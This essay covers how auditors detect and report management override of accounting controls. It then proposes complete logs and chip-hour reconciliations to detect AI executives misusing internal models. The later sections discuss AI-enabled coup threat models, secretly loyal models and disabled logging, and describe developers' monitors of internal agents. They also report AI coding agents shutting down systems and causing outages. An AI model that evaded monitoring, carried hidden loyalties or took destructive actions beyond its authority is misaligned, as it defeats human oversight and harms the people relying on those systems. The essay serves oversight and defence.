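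Sometimes the law forbids these conversations. If auditors have to report a suspected crime under anti-money laundering rules, for instance, the law may prohibit them from alerting the company.

If the chief executive is the suspect, the auditors cannot turn to anyone more senior in management, so they have to rely on the independent directors. In a US listed company, the audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense, so it does not have to use investigators chosen by the chief executive, who could pick undemanding ones.

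Auditors have fewer options when the board is implicated too. The IAASB suggests that auditors get legal advice if they doubt the directors' honesty. They can still refuse to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit, and some countries allow or require them to report to the shareholders or a regulator. In a family firm whose only directors are its chief executive and finance director, the duty in paragraph 65 to inform the board doesn't apply, because there is no separate board.

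Paragraph 67 requires auditors to determine whether law, regulation or ethical rules oblige or entitle them to report outside the company. It doesn't specify an authority or a deadline, presumably because the standard has to work in many legal systems. Where reporting is optional, auditors may weigh the public interest and, if the law allows, consult a regulator in confidence.

### Section 10A

US law is much more specific about public companies. In 1995 Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. It covers illegal acts of any kind, which would include most accounting fraud. The PCAOB's definition of illegal acts, which the Center for Audit Quality (2021) quotes, leaves out personal misconduct unrelated to the business, such as a finance director's drunk driving.

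Under the U.S. Code, an auditor who becomes aware of a possible illegal act, however small, must determine whether it likely occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed.

The matter goes further only if the auditor reaches three conclusions:

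1. The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts.
2. Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made it do so.
3. The auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify a non-standard opinion or a resignation.

The auditor must then report these conclusions directly to the board as soon as practicable. Suppose the board receives the report on a Monday:

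| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday | The company notifies the SEC and gives the auditor a copy of the notice |
| Wednesday, if the auditor received no copy | The auditor sends the SEC its report to the board, whether or not it also resigns |

The Section 10A procedure can work even if every director is involved in the fraud, because the auditor must go to the SEC if the board stays silent. The last steps take two business days, but the earlier ones are weaker because the law sets no fixed limit on how long the auditor may take to reach its conclusions or how long the company may take to act. If the board promptly fires the finance director and corrects the accounts, Section 10A doesn't require anyone to tell the SEC.

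Auditors also have to make a legal judgment for which they have little training. Mondaq's opinion article *US Audit Board Rightly Paused New Plan for Illegal Act Reporting* says that AS 2405, the PCAOB's standard on illegal acts, describes determining illegality as normally beyond an auditor's competence. The plan in the title was the PCAOB's (2023) proposal to replace AS 2405 with wider duties, including identifying relevant laws and regulations.

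### How often auditors use it

Section 10A reports are confidential, but US agencies have published counts of them. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), from the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, counted 29 reports from 1996 to mid-May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gave an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total.

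The SEC received very few Section 10A reports compared with the number of accounting cases it handled. In the fiscal year before the 2003 review, its enforcement staff handled about 600 cases, of which about 23%, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. The SEC was then receiving about seven Section 10A reports a year. Many of those 140 cases would not have met the law's conditions, but the gap is still large.

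In GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, from February 2000, AICPA representatives argued that few reports should be expected, because management or the board usually acts once the auditor raises a problem. SEC staff accepted this as one reason for the low number, but thought auditors might also be deciding that reports weren't required.

The count doesn't show which side of the argument is right, because there would be few reports whether the threat worked or auditors avoided using it. But by May 2003 the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Five of those auditors agreed to suspensions of between one and ten years. Auditors therefore probably failed to make at least some reports that they should have made.

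### Why managers can't simply ignore the auditor

The SEC thinks Section 10A gives auditors "additional leverage" over management. Most of their other leverage also comes from the laws that govern audits, so anyone who used the three override tests for another purpose would not have that leverage.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and resolves its disagreements with management over financial reporting. Committee members must be directors who accept no consulting or advisory fees from the company and have no other affiliation with it. A finance director therefore can't fire the auditors for asking about a journal entry. But the finance director can still complain to the committee that the auditors are slow and expensive, and the Act doesn't bar friends of the chief executive from sitting on the committee.

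Companies also need the auditor's opinion. If the furniture maker's loan requires audited accounts, a disclaimer could alarm the bank as much as low profits, and a long delay might be nearly as bad.

Replacing the auditor also attracts attention. As GAO described the rules in 2003, a public company had to announce the change and disclose any disagreements over accounting or audit scope, along with any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on management's statements. The SEC received about 2,800 of these announcements in fiscal 2002, most of them presumably routine, and its staff reviewed them all. Under AS 2401.82, the old auditor may also have to disclose possible fraud when its successor makes inquiries.

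Auditors have their own reasons to pursue a finding. AS 2401.83 requires them to document the results of their override tests and what they told management and the audit committee, so a PCAOB inspector can later see how they dealt with a suspicious entry. The SEC can penalize a firm that willfully fails to follow the final steps of Section 10A, and any person who caused the violation. If the firm reports to the SEC under those steps, the law protects it from private lawsuits over what it wrote.

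But the penalty covers only what happens after the auditor has reported to the board, so a firm that never concludes that the company has failed to act doesn't risk it. The SEC can still use its other powers, as it did against Andersen's lead partner on the WorldCom audit, but it issued that order six years after the fraud came to light.

### The company still pays the fee

The audit committee sets the fee, but the company pays it, and an audit firm that loses a client may lose many years of income. In 2022 the SEC's chief accountant warned that managers may pressure auditors over fees or insist on tight deadlines. An auditor who stops work for six weeks over one journal entry can expect some pressure of both kinds.

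Congress has limited the problem without removing it. The lead partner has to leave the audit after five years, and the firm can't sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping and valuations. The audit committee must approve most of the services still allowed in advance. But the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so each new partner takes over a relationship the firm wants to preserve. Advance approval might not have helped at Enron, since the directors who approved Raptor I would probably have approved Andersen's fee for helping to design it.

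## How well the procedures detect override

An auditor's right to go to the audit committee or the SEC is of little use if the audit tests seldom find anything. Evaluating the tests involves three separate questions: how often senior managers take part in accounting fraud, how often auditors find it, and whether auditors carry out the required tests properly. Most of the published figures come from frauds that grew large enough to be investigated, so they leave out much of what auditors stopped early.

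### How often top managers are involved

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) covers 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraudulent reporting in 1,759 enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. An earlier study for the same sponsor, covering 1987 to 1997, put the last figure at 83%. The typical fraud ran for two years, so auditors usually had more than one chance to find it.

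Most of the companies and people named in these cases neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so being named does not establish guilt. Within two years of the SEC's last release on a case, prosecutors had indicted 21% of the chief executives and won convictions against 64% of those indicted, or about 13% of all the chief executives. The sample also depends on which cases the SEC chooses, since it can't pursue every fraud. Beasley and colleagues warn that it may favour cases it expects to win. If it also prefers cases against senior people, which seems plausible, the 89% figure is too high for accounting fraud in general.

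*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives a much lower figure. It surveyed fraud examiners about cases they had investigated, and owners and executives were the main culprits in only 16% of 2,402 cases. But the ACFE counts every kind of fraud against employers. About 90% of its cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. A warehouse worker can steal stock without the finance director's help, but publishing false accounts usually takes someone near the top.

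The executives' frauds also caused a median loss of $475,000 and lasted a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for frauds by ordinary employees.

The ACFE also reports that override of existing controls was the main weakness behind 19% of the frauds. The share was about a fifth at every level, from staff to owners, so the figure presumably includes cases such as a clerk borrowing a colleague's password and doesn't measure management override as auditors use the term.

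### How often auditors find it

Virtually all the companies in the SEC cases had received an unqualified audit opinion, the ordinary favourable kind, on their last set of false accounts. Large audit firms did not obviously do better than small ones. The six (later four) largest firms audited 79% of the fraudulent companies and 83% of a matched group of honest companies.

The sample almost guarantees a result this bad, because a collection of published frauds consists largely of the ones auditors missed. If the furniture maker's auditors find the false $40,000 entry in January and the company removes it before publishing its accounts, no investor sees a false figure and the SEC probably never opens a case. The sample would look much the same if auditors had caught nine out of ten frauds before the accounts were published.

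The ACFE's figure for outside auditors is even less flattering:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 2% |

That 2% is weak evidence that audits are useless against fraud, because it mostly reflects frauds that auditors weren't looking for. A $50,000 theft at a large company, for example, is immaterial, and a financial audit isn't designed to find it.

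External auditors found about 48 of the 2,402 cases (2%), and about 144 cases (6%) involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that matters here. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, so the auditors may have found anywhere from none to about a third of the frauds involving false statements.

The survey has its own biases. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated, and the ACFE counted only completed investigations with an identified culprit. About 59% of the examiners worked in-house, and only 2% were external auditors by profession. In-house examiners may never hear about an entry that the auditors questioned and the finance department quietly reversed. They are also unlikely to get permission to investigate the chief executive.

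The 43% figure for tips is more useful to auditors because employees provided more than half of the tips. Auditors who question accounting staff about unusual entries are therefore questioning part of the group that provides the most tips.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) provides the better evidence for large companies. It covers reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Auditors revealed 14% of the frauds, compared with 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% for the media and 6% for the SEC. The revised 2009 version still concluded that detection did not depend on investors, the SEC and auditors, who are usually expected to detect fraud.

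Fourteen percent is seven times the ACFE's figure, presumably in large part because these frauds misled investors, so detecting them was closer to an auditor's job. But the sample came from shareholder lawsuits and excluded suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Shareholders rarely sue over a misstatement that never reached them, so this study also misses frauds that auditors stopped before publication.

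The SEC cases also help explain why fraud is hard to find from the outside. About 79% of the fraudulent companies had disclosed a deal with a related party, but so had 71% of the honest ones. An auditor who treated every such deal as a sign of fraud would suspect most honest companies. A recent change of auditor was a better signal, but only 26% of the fraudulent companies had one, compared with 12% of the honest ones.

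### How much fraud nobody finds

Counts of detected frauds don't show how many remain hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom, to estimate that number.

When Andersen failed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine them closely. Journalists and short sellers were also scrutinizing these companies. The researchers compared how often frauds begun before the end of November 2001 were discovered at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

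Suppose each group has 1,000 companies, 30 of which are committing fraud. The extra scrutiny exposes all 30 among Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes only 10 in the other group. The detection rate under ordinary scrutiny is therefore 10 out of 30, or one-third. This calculation assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients.

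The second assumption is obviously too strong, so the calculation overstates the ordinary detection rate. If the scrutiny had exposed only 24 of the 30 frauds, for example, the calculation would give ten divided by 24, or 42%, when the true rate was one-third.

The estimates depend on what counts as fraud:

| Type of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud of the kind auditors expose | 29% |
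| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Cases leading to SEC accounting enforcement | 52% |

The researchers' best overall estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this they conclude that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the cases settled without a verdict.

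The assumption that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other auditors' clients needs more care, given Andersen's reputation. The researchers checked eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. For example, five of every 270 or so had a fraud that an auditor exposed, a slightly lower rate than among other auditors' clients. Measures of caught fraud can't settle this, because a lax auditor might have had more fraud among its clients and caught a smaller share of it. But two of the other measures use statistical patterns in the published accounts, which don't depend on anyone having caught the fraud, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on those either.

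A harder problem is that suspicion of former Andersen clients can also produce weak allegations. If some of these companies settled lawsuits over conduct that wasn't fraudulent, the study would overstate hidden fraud. The researchers call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound, which is right only if such cases were rare.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the share of all frauds that auditors expose. If about a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose 14% of those, auditors expose about 5% of the total. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud of all kinds raises this to nearly 7%. Neither estimate includes misstatements that auditors corrected before publication. Both also reflect an older form of auditing, since the frauds in the Andersen comparison all began before the three override tests entered US standards together in 2002.

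### Whether auditors do the tests properly

A test can miss fraud because the manager hid it well or because the auditor hardly carried out the test. Inspections provide limited evidence of the second problem.

The January 2025 list of journal entry deficiencies from PCAOB staff includes basic failures. Some auditors did not learn how the company prepared its accounts or what controls it had over journal entries. Some did not identify and select any entries to test for fraud. The staff also warn that managers can override controls through automated systems, so an auditor who tests only hand-typed entries may miss some overrides.

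The list is based on inspections of firms that audit smaller public companies. It doesn't include how common each failure was, so we can't use it to estimate what share of small firms skip the selection of entries.

Later inspection results do have rates, but for all serious deficiencies together. An audit appears in Part I.A of an inspection report if the auditor did not gather enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on internal control. These are the 2025 results for six large US firms, from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

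| Audit firm | Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| Deloitte & Touche | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO USA | 34% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Smaller firms do worse. The 2024 rate was 61% at firms that the PCAOB inspects only every three years, according to Ciferi's *PCAOB inspection findings*, a blog post that cites a PCAOB staff report.

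The Big Four's improvement may be partly an artefact of the inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of 17% in 2025, or 14% excluding 2022. It considers a smaller improvement plausible but is sceptical of the reported 8%, partly because the PCAOB announced and analysed the previous year's gains but said almost nothing about these. This evidence is circumstantial, but the rate alone can't show whether audits got better or inspectors found less.

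The PCAOB mostly picks audits that it considers risky, so the deficiency rates probably overstate problems in the average audit. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. An auditor who never tests a journal entry at an honest company has a serious deficiency but has missed no false entries. An auditor can also test sixty entries exactly as the standard requires and miss a false one elsewhere in the ledger.

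The PCAOB reviewed 103 audits of brokers and dealers in 2025. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) lists journal entries among the three areas with the most deficiencies, along with revenue and the evaluation of audit results. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults of some kind in 66% of the audits, down from more than 75% a year earlier. A good number of these auditors still struggle with journal entry testing, the most mechanical of the override tests, more than twenty years after the tests became compulsory.

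Inspectors mainly check whether auditors did the required work. Experiments are better suited to testing whether auditors change that work when they suspect a problem. In both the research Ramos reviewed and the experiments by Backof and colleagues, auditors were better at noticing a problem than at responding to it.

These results suggest that many auditors need help deciding how to act on a suspicion more than they need another list of warning signs. But auditors in an experiment don't have a client waiting for the opinion or a budget that has already run out. In a real audit, they may respond less because of these pressures, or more because a mistake could end their career.

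### Frauds that never happen

Some managers may refrain from manipulating the accounts because they expect auditors to check them. Counts of detected frauds don't measure this deterrence, which can even make the tests look less effective because there are fewer frauds to find.

Suppose 100 finance directors are tempted to falsify their accounts. Thirty would do it crudely, with large year-end entries that the tests would always find. The other 70 would hide the fraud well, and auditors would find only four of those frauds. If nobody is deterred, auditors catch 34 of 100 frauds. If knowing about the tests deters the 30 crude fraudsters, auditors catch four of 70. The detection rate falls from 34% to about 6%, although there are 30 fewer frauds and the auditors are as good as before.

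The SEC cases can't help here, and Beasley and colleagues say their method gives no insight into whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act deterred fraud. They also doubt that punishment is enough. The SEC barred at least one person from running a public company in 47% of the cases, and most of the chief executives and finance chiefs lost or left their jobs, yet frauds continued. But the sample, by definition, includes only people whom the threat of punishment had failed to stop.

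The ACFE's data are weak support for unpredictable testing. Companies that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than companies that didn't, and their frauds lasted half as long. But all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, and a written code of conduct was among the four with the largest reductions. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve fraud losses. More likely, well-run companies have codes of conduct, surprise audits and smaller frauds. The survey also covers only companies where a fraud occurred, so any reduction that surprise audits do cause mostly reflects faster detection.

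Dyck and colleagues come closest to measuring deterrence, but they calculate only a break-even point. They estimate that fraud cost shareholders of US public companies $254 billion in 2004, and they take the annual cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to be $19.9 billion. To justify that cost, the Act would have to reduce the share of companies that start a fraud from 10% to about 9%. They leave open whether it did.

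The three override tests are a small part of what companies pay for under the Act and in their audits, so they would presumably need to deter far fewer frauds to justify their cost. This is a reasonable argument for keeping cheap tests when their effect is uncertain, but it isn't evidence that they deter fraud.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of the three tests. This is hard to do because every audit must include them, so there is no comparison group of similar companies audited without them.

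Comparing the years before and after 2002 doesn't show how well the procedures detect override. According to Dyck and colleagues, people with an explicit duty to detect fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than 50% afterwards. Better testing of journal entries could have contributed to the increase, but in the same short period Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress created the PCAOB, and executives and auditors saw what happened to people who got caught. The SEC cases provide little evidence about the later years, because only 61 of the 347 companies had issued false accounts for any period after 2002.

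Researchers could measure detection more directly by planting false entries in copies of real ledgers and giving the copies to working audit teams, much as the studies of automated detection did with software. The teams would need realistic paperwork, including some forged invoices, or the exercise would test only how well they filter a list. Ideally, they wouldn't know they were in a study.

A regulator could go further and require extra override tests in a random half of audits. This would be expensive because fraud is rare. Suppose 10% of companies are committing fraud and the extra tests double the auditors' detection rate from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 companies in each group, auditors would find about five frauds without the extra tests and ten with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling at the usual significance level,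 the regulator would need about 4,700 audits in each group.

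## Building a complete record of AI executives' queries and compute jobs

An AI developer's chief executive could misuse the company's models without making a false entry in its accounts. The executive might have a model search staff messages to find out who spoke to a journalist, or have it plan a campaign to replace the board's independent directors. Tests of the ledger would reveal neither, so reviewers looking for this kind of misuse would need a different population, made up of what executives asked the models to do and what they ran on the company's chips.

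### Why AI executives are a concern

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe an extreme version of the problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order or tell others about it. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would need far fewer of them.

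The paper warns about the people who run AI developers, as well as heads of state and generals. It predicts that developers will restrict access to their most dangerous models, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, including unmonitored access, by arguing that it would save time or reduce legal liability. Employees would find this hard to prevent. Senior people also influence who gets computing power, so they could direct more of it to their own projects. In the worst case, a chief executive has AI systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation passes that loyalty to the next until governments and armies are using the models.

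According to an April 2025 analysis, this would take models much more capable than those of the time. Smaller abuses would not need such capable models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. It also warns that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals. Executives can usually get the permissions they ask for.

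Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, to divide model development among several teams, and to make their security robust against even the most senior insiders. Staff could use models without safeguards only through interfaces that log their use, or with several people's permission. Some work, such as training a model without safeguards to test it, can be legitimate or harmful. Forethought suggests developers could allow such work by default, log it, and later check it against the person's official duties. Jobs that use a lot of compute would need approval from more people and a closer review.

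Checking a person's use of models and compute against their duties is similar to an auditor asking why a finance director posted a journal entry. Forethought doesn't make that comparison, and nobody seems to have proposed testing AI executives' use the way auditors test for management override. The comparison from here on is therefore a suggestion.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup is probably powerful enough to have the logging switched off. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk, but replies that a leader can't single-handedly remove some safeguards, such as terms in government contracts, and that other powerful people would resist losing their influence. It also thinks many culprits would act only if they already had an easy chance.

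The point about opportunists seems most relevant to record-keeping. An executive who would never order engineers to delete a log might still ask an unlogged model for help against a critic. If a leader has already decided to seize power and controls the staff who run the logging system, a record could at best provide an early warning, and only if someone outside that leader's control saw it in time.

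Monitoring may also discourage executives from sharing information. The European Corporate Governance Institute's *AI in the boardroom* describes a model in which AI makes it more tempting for a chief executive to act alone, which makes open communication with the company harder. Firms then weaken their monitoring to keep information flowing. If the model is right, a board that read its chief executive's queries every week might hear less from the executive directly. This is a stronger reason to limit who reads the record and when than to keep no record.

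### What belongs in the population

| Type of record | Example | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The chief executive asks a model how to win a board vote | A single request can matter even if it uses almost no compute |
| Agent session | An agent spends six hours reading company files and writing code | One instruction can lead to thousands of actions |
| Training job | A team adjusts a model on 500 chips for two days | The result is a model that may behave differently |
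| Inference job | A group of chips runs a finished model that answers staff queries | Reviewers need to know where models are running |
| Change to permissions or logging | An administrator gives an executive access to a model without safeguards | It affects what the executive can do, or what later records will contain |

Changes to permissions and logging are the closest thing to override in its ordinary sense, but they are easy to overlook because they use no AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how developers govern their internal use of AI, recommends full access for selected staff and AI systems, limited or no access for others, and narrower permissions as the systems become more capable. Under such a policy, moving an executive into the full-access group would be an important event, much like giving the furniture maker's finance director an administrator's login.

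Reviewers should start with records of the whole company's queries and compute jobs, then pick out those that came from executives. If they receive only a list of executives' queries, they have no total to compare it with and must trust that the sender attributed every query correctly. Auditors extract journal entries without filtering by user for much the same reason.

### What each record should contain

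| Field | Contents | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and times | A consecutive number, with start and end times | A gap in the numbers may reveal a missing record |
| Account | The account that made the request | It's the first step towards finding the person |
| Originator | The person whose instruction led to the request, and that person's duties | Reviewers can compare the work with the person's job |
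| Parent record | The number of the session or job that started this one | It connects an agent's work to the original instruction |
| Model and safeguards | The exact version, and whether it refuses harmful requests | The same request may be riskier without safeguards |
| Content | The request, the answer, and any tools and files the model used | A label such as "research" reveals little about the purpose |
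| Purpose and approval | The project, who approved the work, and when | Reviewers can check both against other evidence |
| Compute | Which chips the job used, and for how long | The reconciliation depends on it |
| Result | Where the output went, and a fingerprint of any new model | Reviewers can tell whether someone later altered the model |
| Settings | For a change to permissions or logging, the old setting, the new one and the end date | A temporary exemption may still be in force a year later |

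Not every field applies to every record. A query doesn't produce a new model, and an executive asking a quick question shouldn't have to name a project and wait for approval.

A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Forethought proposes taking a model's fingerprint immediately after training and saving copies in several safe places. Developers could do the same with each day's log. If an administrator later changed a record, that day's log would no longer match its saved fingerprint, although the fingerprint wouldn't show what the original record contained.

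The content field will cause the most arguments. Executives ask models about lawsuits, mergers and employees' medical leave, and have good reasons to keep those conversations from most colleagues. A developer could encrypt the text of sensitive queries and leave the other fields readable. Reviewers would still see, for example, that the chief executive had a two-hour session with a helpful-only model on a Sunday night, and could request the text through a procedure the company had agreed on. Omitting the session from the log would protect the executive's privacy only slightly better and would make the population incomplete.

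### Tracing work back to an executive

Suppose a chief executive asks an assistant to find out whether a small model could draft contracts as well as the company's best one. The assistant passes the task to an AI agent, which starts a second agent. The second agent trains a small model on 400 chips for 50 hours (20,000 chip-hours) through "research-batch", an account that thirty people share. The job therefore appears under the account's name instead of the chief executive's.

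To connect the job to the chief executive, reviewers have to follow four links:

1. The training job leads back to the second agent's session.
2. That session leads back to the first agent's session.
3. The first agent's session leads back to the assistant's account.
4. The assistant was acting for the chief executive.

Software can record the first three automatically by copying each session's number into whatever that session starts. This also solves most of the shared-account problem, as long as people and agents have to identify themselves before using the account.

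The fourth link is an office conversation that no software recorded. The company could require the assistant to enter the name of whoever requested the work. Reviewers should treat that entry as weaker evidence than an automatic link, because the assistant may forget to fill it in or be under pressure to leave it blank. They can also interview assistants separately, as auditors interview accounting clerks, and compare the answers with emails and calendars.

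If AI systems replace much of the staff, auditors will have fewer people to interview. Diana Henze noticed HealthSouth's strange entries because managers had to ask her to reopen the accounts. An AI agent given the same request might reopen them without telling anyone. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, but defining when an agent should report an executive for something less extreme would be harder.

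When someone delegates authority to an AI agent, the delegation needs its own record. Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026) describes two outages that Amazon's cloud business reportedly suffered after AI coding agents decided to shut down certain systems. Two engineers would normally have made that decision, but one engineer with expanded authority had delegated it to the agent. A log that named only the agent would not have shown who delegated the decision or that the usual second engineer was missing. Recording the delegation as a change to permissions would show who gave the agent its authority and when.

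Reviewers could also attribute too many jobs to executives. The chief executive presumably approved the company's research plan, so nearly every training job loosely follows from the chief executive's instructions. Counting them all would make the executive-originated population almost the same as the whole company's. One workable rule would leave out jobs that belong to an approved project and went through its ordinary approvals. A job would count if an executive or an executive's office specified the task, asked for an exception to the usual process, or was the only recipient of the results. The contract-drafting experiment would count because the chief executive specified the task, even though it was probably harmless.

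Some records will still have no known originator. Reviewers should keep these in a separate group, because treating them as ordinary staff work would assume that no executive originated them, which the review is supposed to test.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The records for a month have to account for a fixed total of chip-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in that month. This total provides a check on the records, even though computing has no debits and credits to reconcile as a ledger does.

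Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and the reviewers examine a 30-day month:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 7,200,000 |
| Recorded jobs | −6,300,000 |
| Idle time | −600,000 |
| Maintenance | −200,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

One chip provides 720 chip-hours a month, so the unexplained amount equals about 139 chips running all month. That is only 1.4% of the total, but five times the size of the contract-drafting experiment.

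This check is stronger than its accounting counterpart in one respect. The ledger still reconciles if the furniture maker throws away a supplier's invoice, but an unrecorded training job occupies chips, so the recorded jobs won't account for all the chip time used.

The gap appears only if the figures come from separate sources. The job list comes from the software that assigns work to chips. The number of chips should come from purchase and rental records, checked against the equipment in the data centres, and idle time should come from readings of the chips' activity or power use. If the company instead calculates idle time by subtracting jobs and maintenance from the total, it will get 700,000 chip-hours, and the reconciliation will balance every month even if jobs are missing from the list.

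Most gaps will probably have ordinary explanations. For example, the reviewers might find that 250 of the chips weren't working for the first ten days, or 240 hours, which would explain 60,000 of the missing 100,000 chip-hours. If the activity readings could be wrong by half a percent of the total, or 36,000 chip-hours, nearly all of the other 40,000 could be measurement error. The developer would need to decide in advance how large a gap requires an investigation.

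Reviewers would also learn more from totals for shorter periods. The 100,000 chip-hours could be 139 chips running all month, or 1,000 chips running for 100 hours. Averaged over the month, the second case is easy to mistake for noise, but during those 100 hours it would be 10% of the company's capacity. Separate totals for each data centre would narrow the search further and keep an overcount in one place from cancelling an undercount in another.

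The total can balance even if reviewers don't know who was responsible for some of the work. If jobs with no known originator used 5% of the 6.3 million recorded chip-hours, that would be 315,000 chip-hours, more than three times the unexplained amount. Reviewers should report both the unexplained chip-hours and those used by jobs with no known originator.

Chip accounting is well suited to catching some of the gravest risks. Forethought wants stricter safeguards for work that uses large amounts of compute, because such work is more likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards or to instill a secret loyalty that others can't detect. A job that large should be hard to miss when chip use is carefully reconciled.

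### Why queries need a separate count

A harmful query may use almost no compute. Suppose an executive sends 50 long queries, and each one occupies eight chips for 30 seconds. Together they use about 3.3 chip-hours, or 1/30,000 of the unexplained amount in the table. The share would usually be even smaller, because the same chips can answer many people's queries at once.

Measuring the chips more accurately wouldn't reveal individual queries. The company might run its internal chatbot on 2,000 chips all month, which the job list would show as a single inference job of 1.44 million chip-hours. The reconciliation would count all those hours as explained but contain no information about the millions of queries inside the job.

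Reviewers could instead compare the number of queries in the log with a separate count from the software that runs the model. If that software answered 4,200,000 queries during the month and the log contains 4,199,950, 50 are missing, however little compute they used. Consecutive numbers would help show when the missing queries occurred. As with the chips, this works best if different teams maintain the two counts.

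Counting queries works only for the copies of a model that reviewers know about. The chip reconciliation helps them find the others, because every copy has to run on chips. The chip total must include rented chips, which reviewers can look for in cloud providers' invoices. Neither check covers an executive who asks another company's chatbot for advice, but that executive isn't using the developer's restricted models.

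Even a perfect count shows only that the records exist. All 50 queries could be in the log under the right name and still look like ordinary questions about company strategy.

### What developers log and monitor in 2026

AI developers already keep some of these records, mainly because they worry about their AI agents. A separate model typically reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity, which people then examine.

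OpenAI has described its system for monitoring coding agents several times this year. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company was using one of its own models to review the agents' sessions after they ended. The model examined the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. Tarre called the disclosure a rare look at a leading developer's practice.

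By October the system included probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents once left out some training runs, but the company has since extended it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it monitored most internal uses of its models, including all that involve tools.

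That coverage makes sense for catching dangerous agents, which need tools to do most kinds of damage. A population for testing executives would have to include every internal use, because a request for advice may involve no tools. A developer could store every session but monitor only some of them, and the rest would still be available for later testing.

The purpose of the monitoring matters more than its coverage. In March, OpenAI used its reviewing model to look for conduct that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, likewise treats monitoring during training and deployment as a way of measuring how models behave. Checking conduct against the user's intent would not catch an executive's misuse of a model, because the executive intends it, just as a finance director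 intends a false journal entry. The company's rules might still cover the misuse, but monitoring could detect a breach only if the rules applied to executives and the record showed what each executive's job was.

Developers also have to keep the records long enough to test them. For a yearly test, that means a full year plus the time the test takes. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that in late September OpenAI was reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January, so the company had kept at least some logs for about nine months.

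A company can clearly record senior people's AI use by name, at least for simple counts. Radical Compliance mentions a company that tracks each person's weekly log-ins to its AI tools to see whether its senior people are using AI enough.

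## Testing executives' queries and compute jobs

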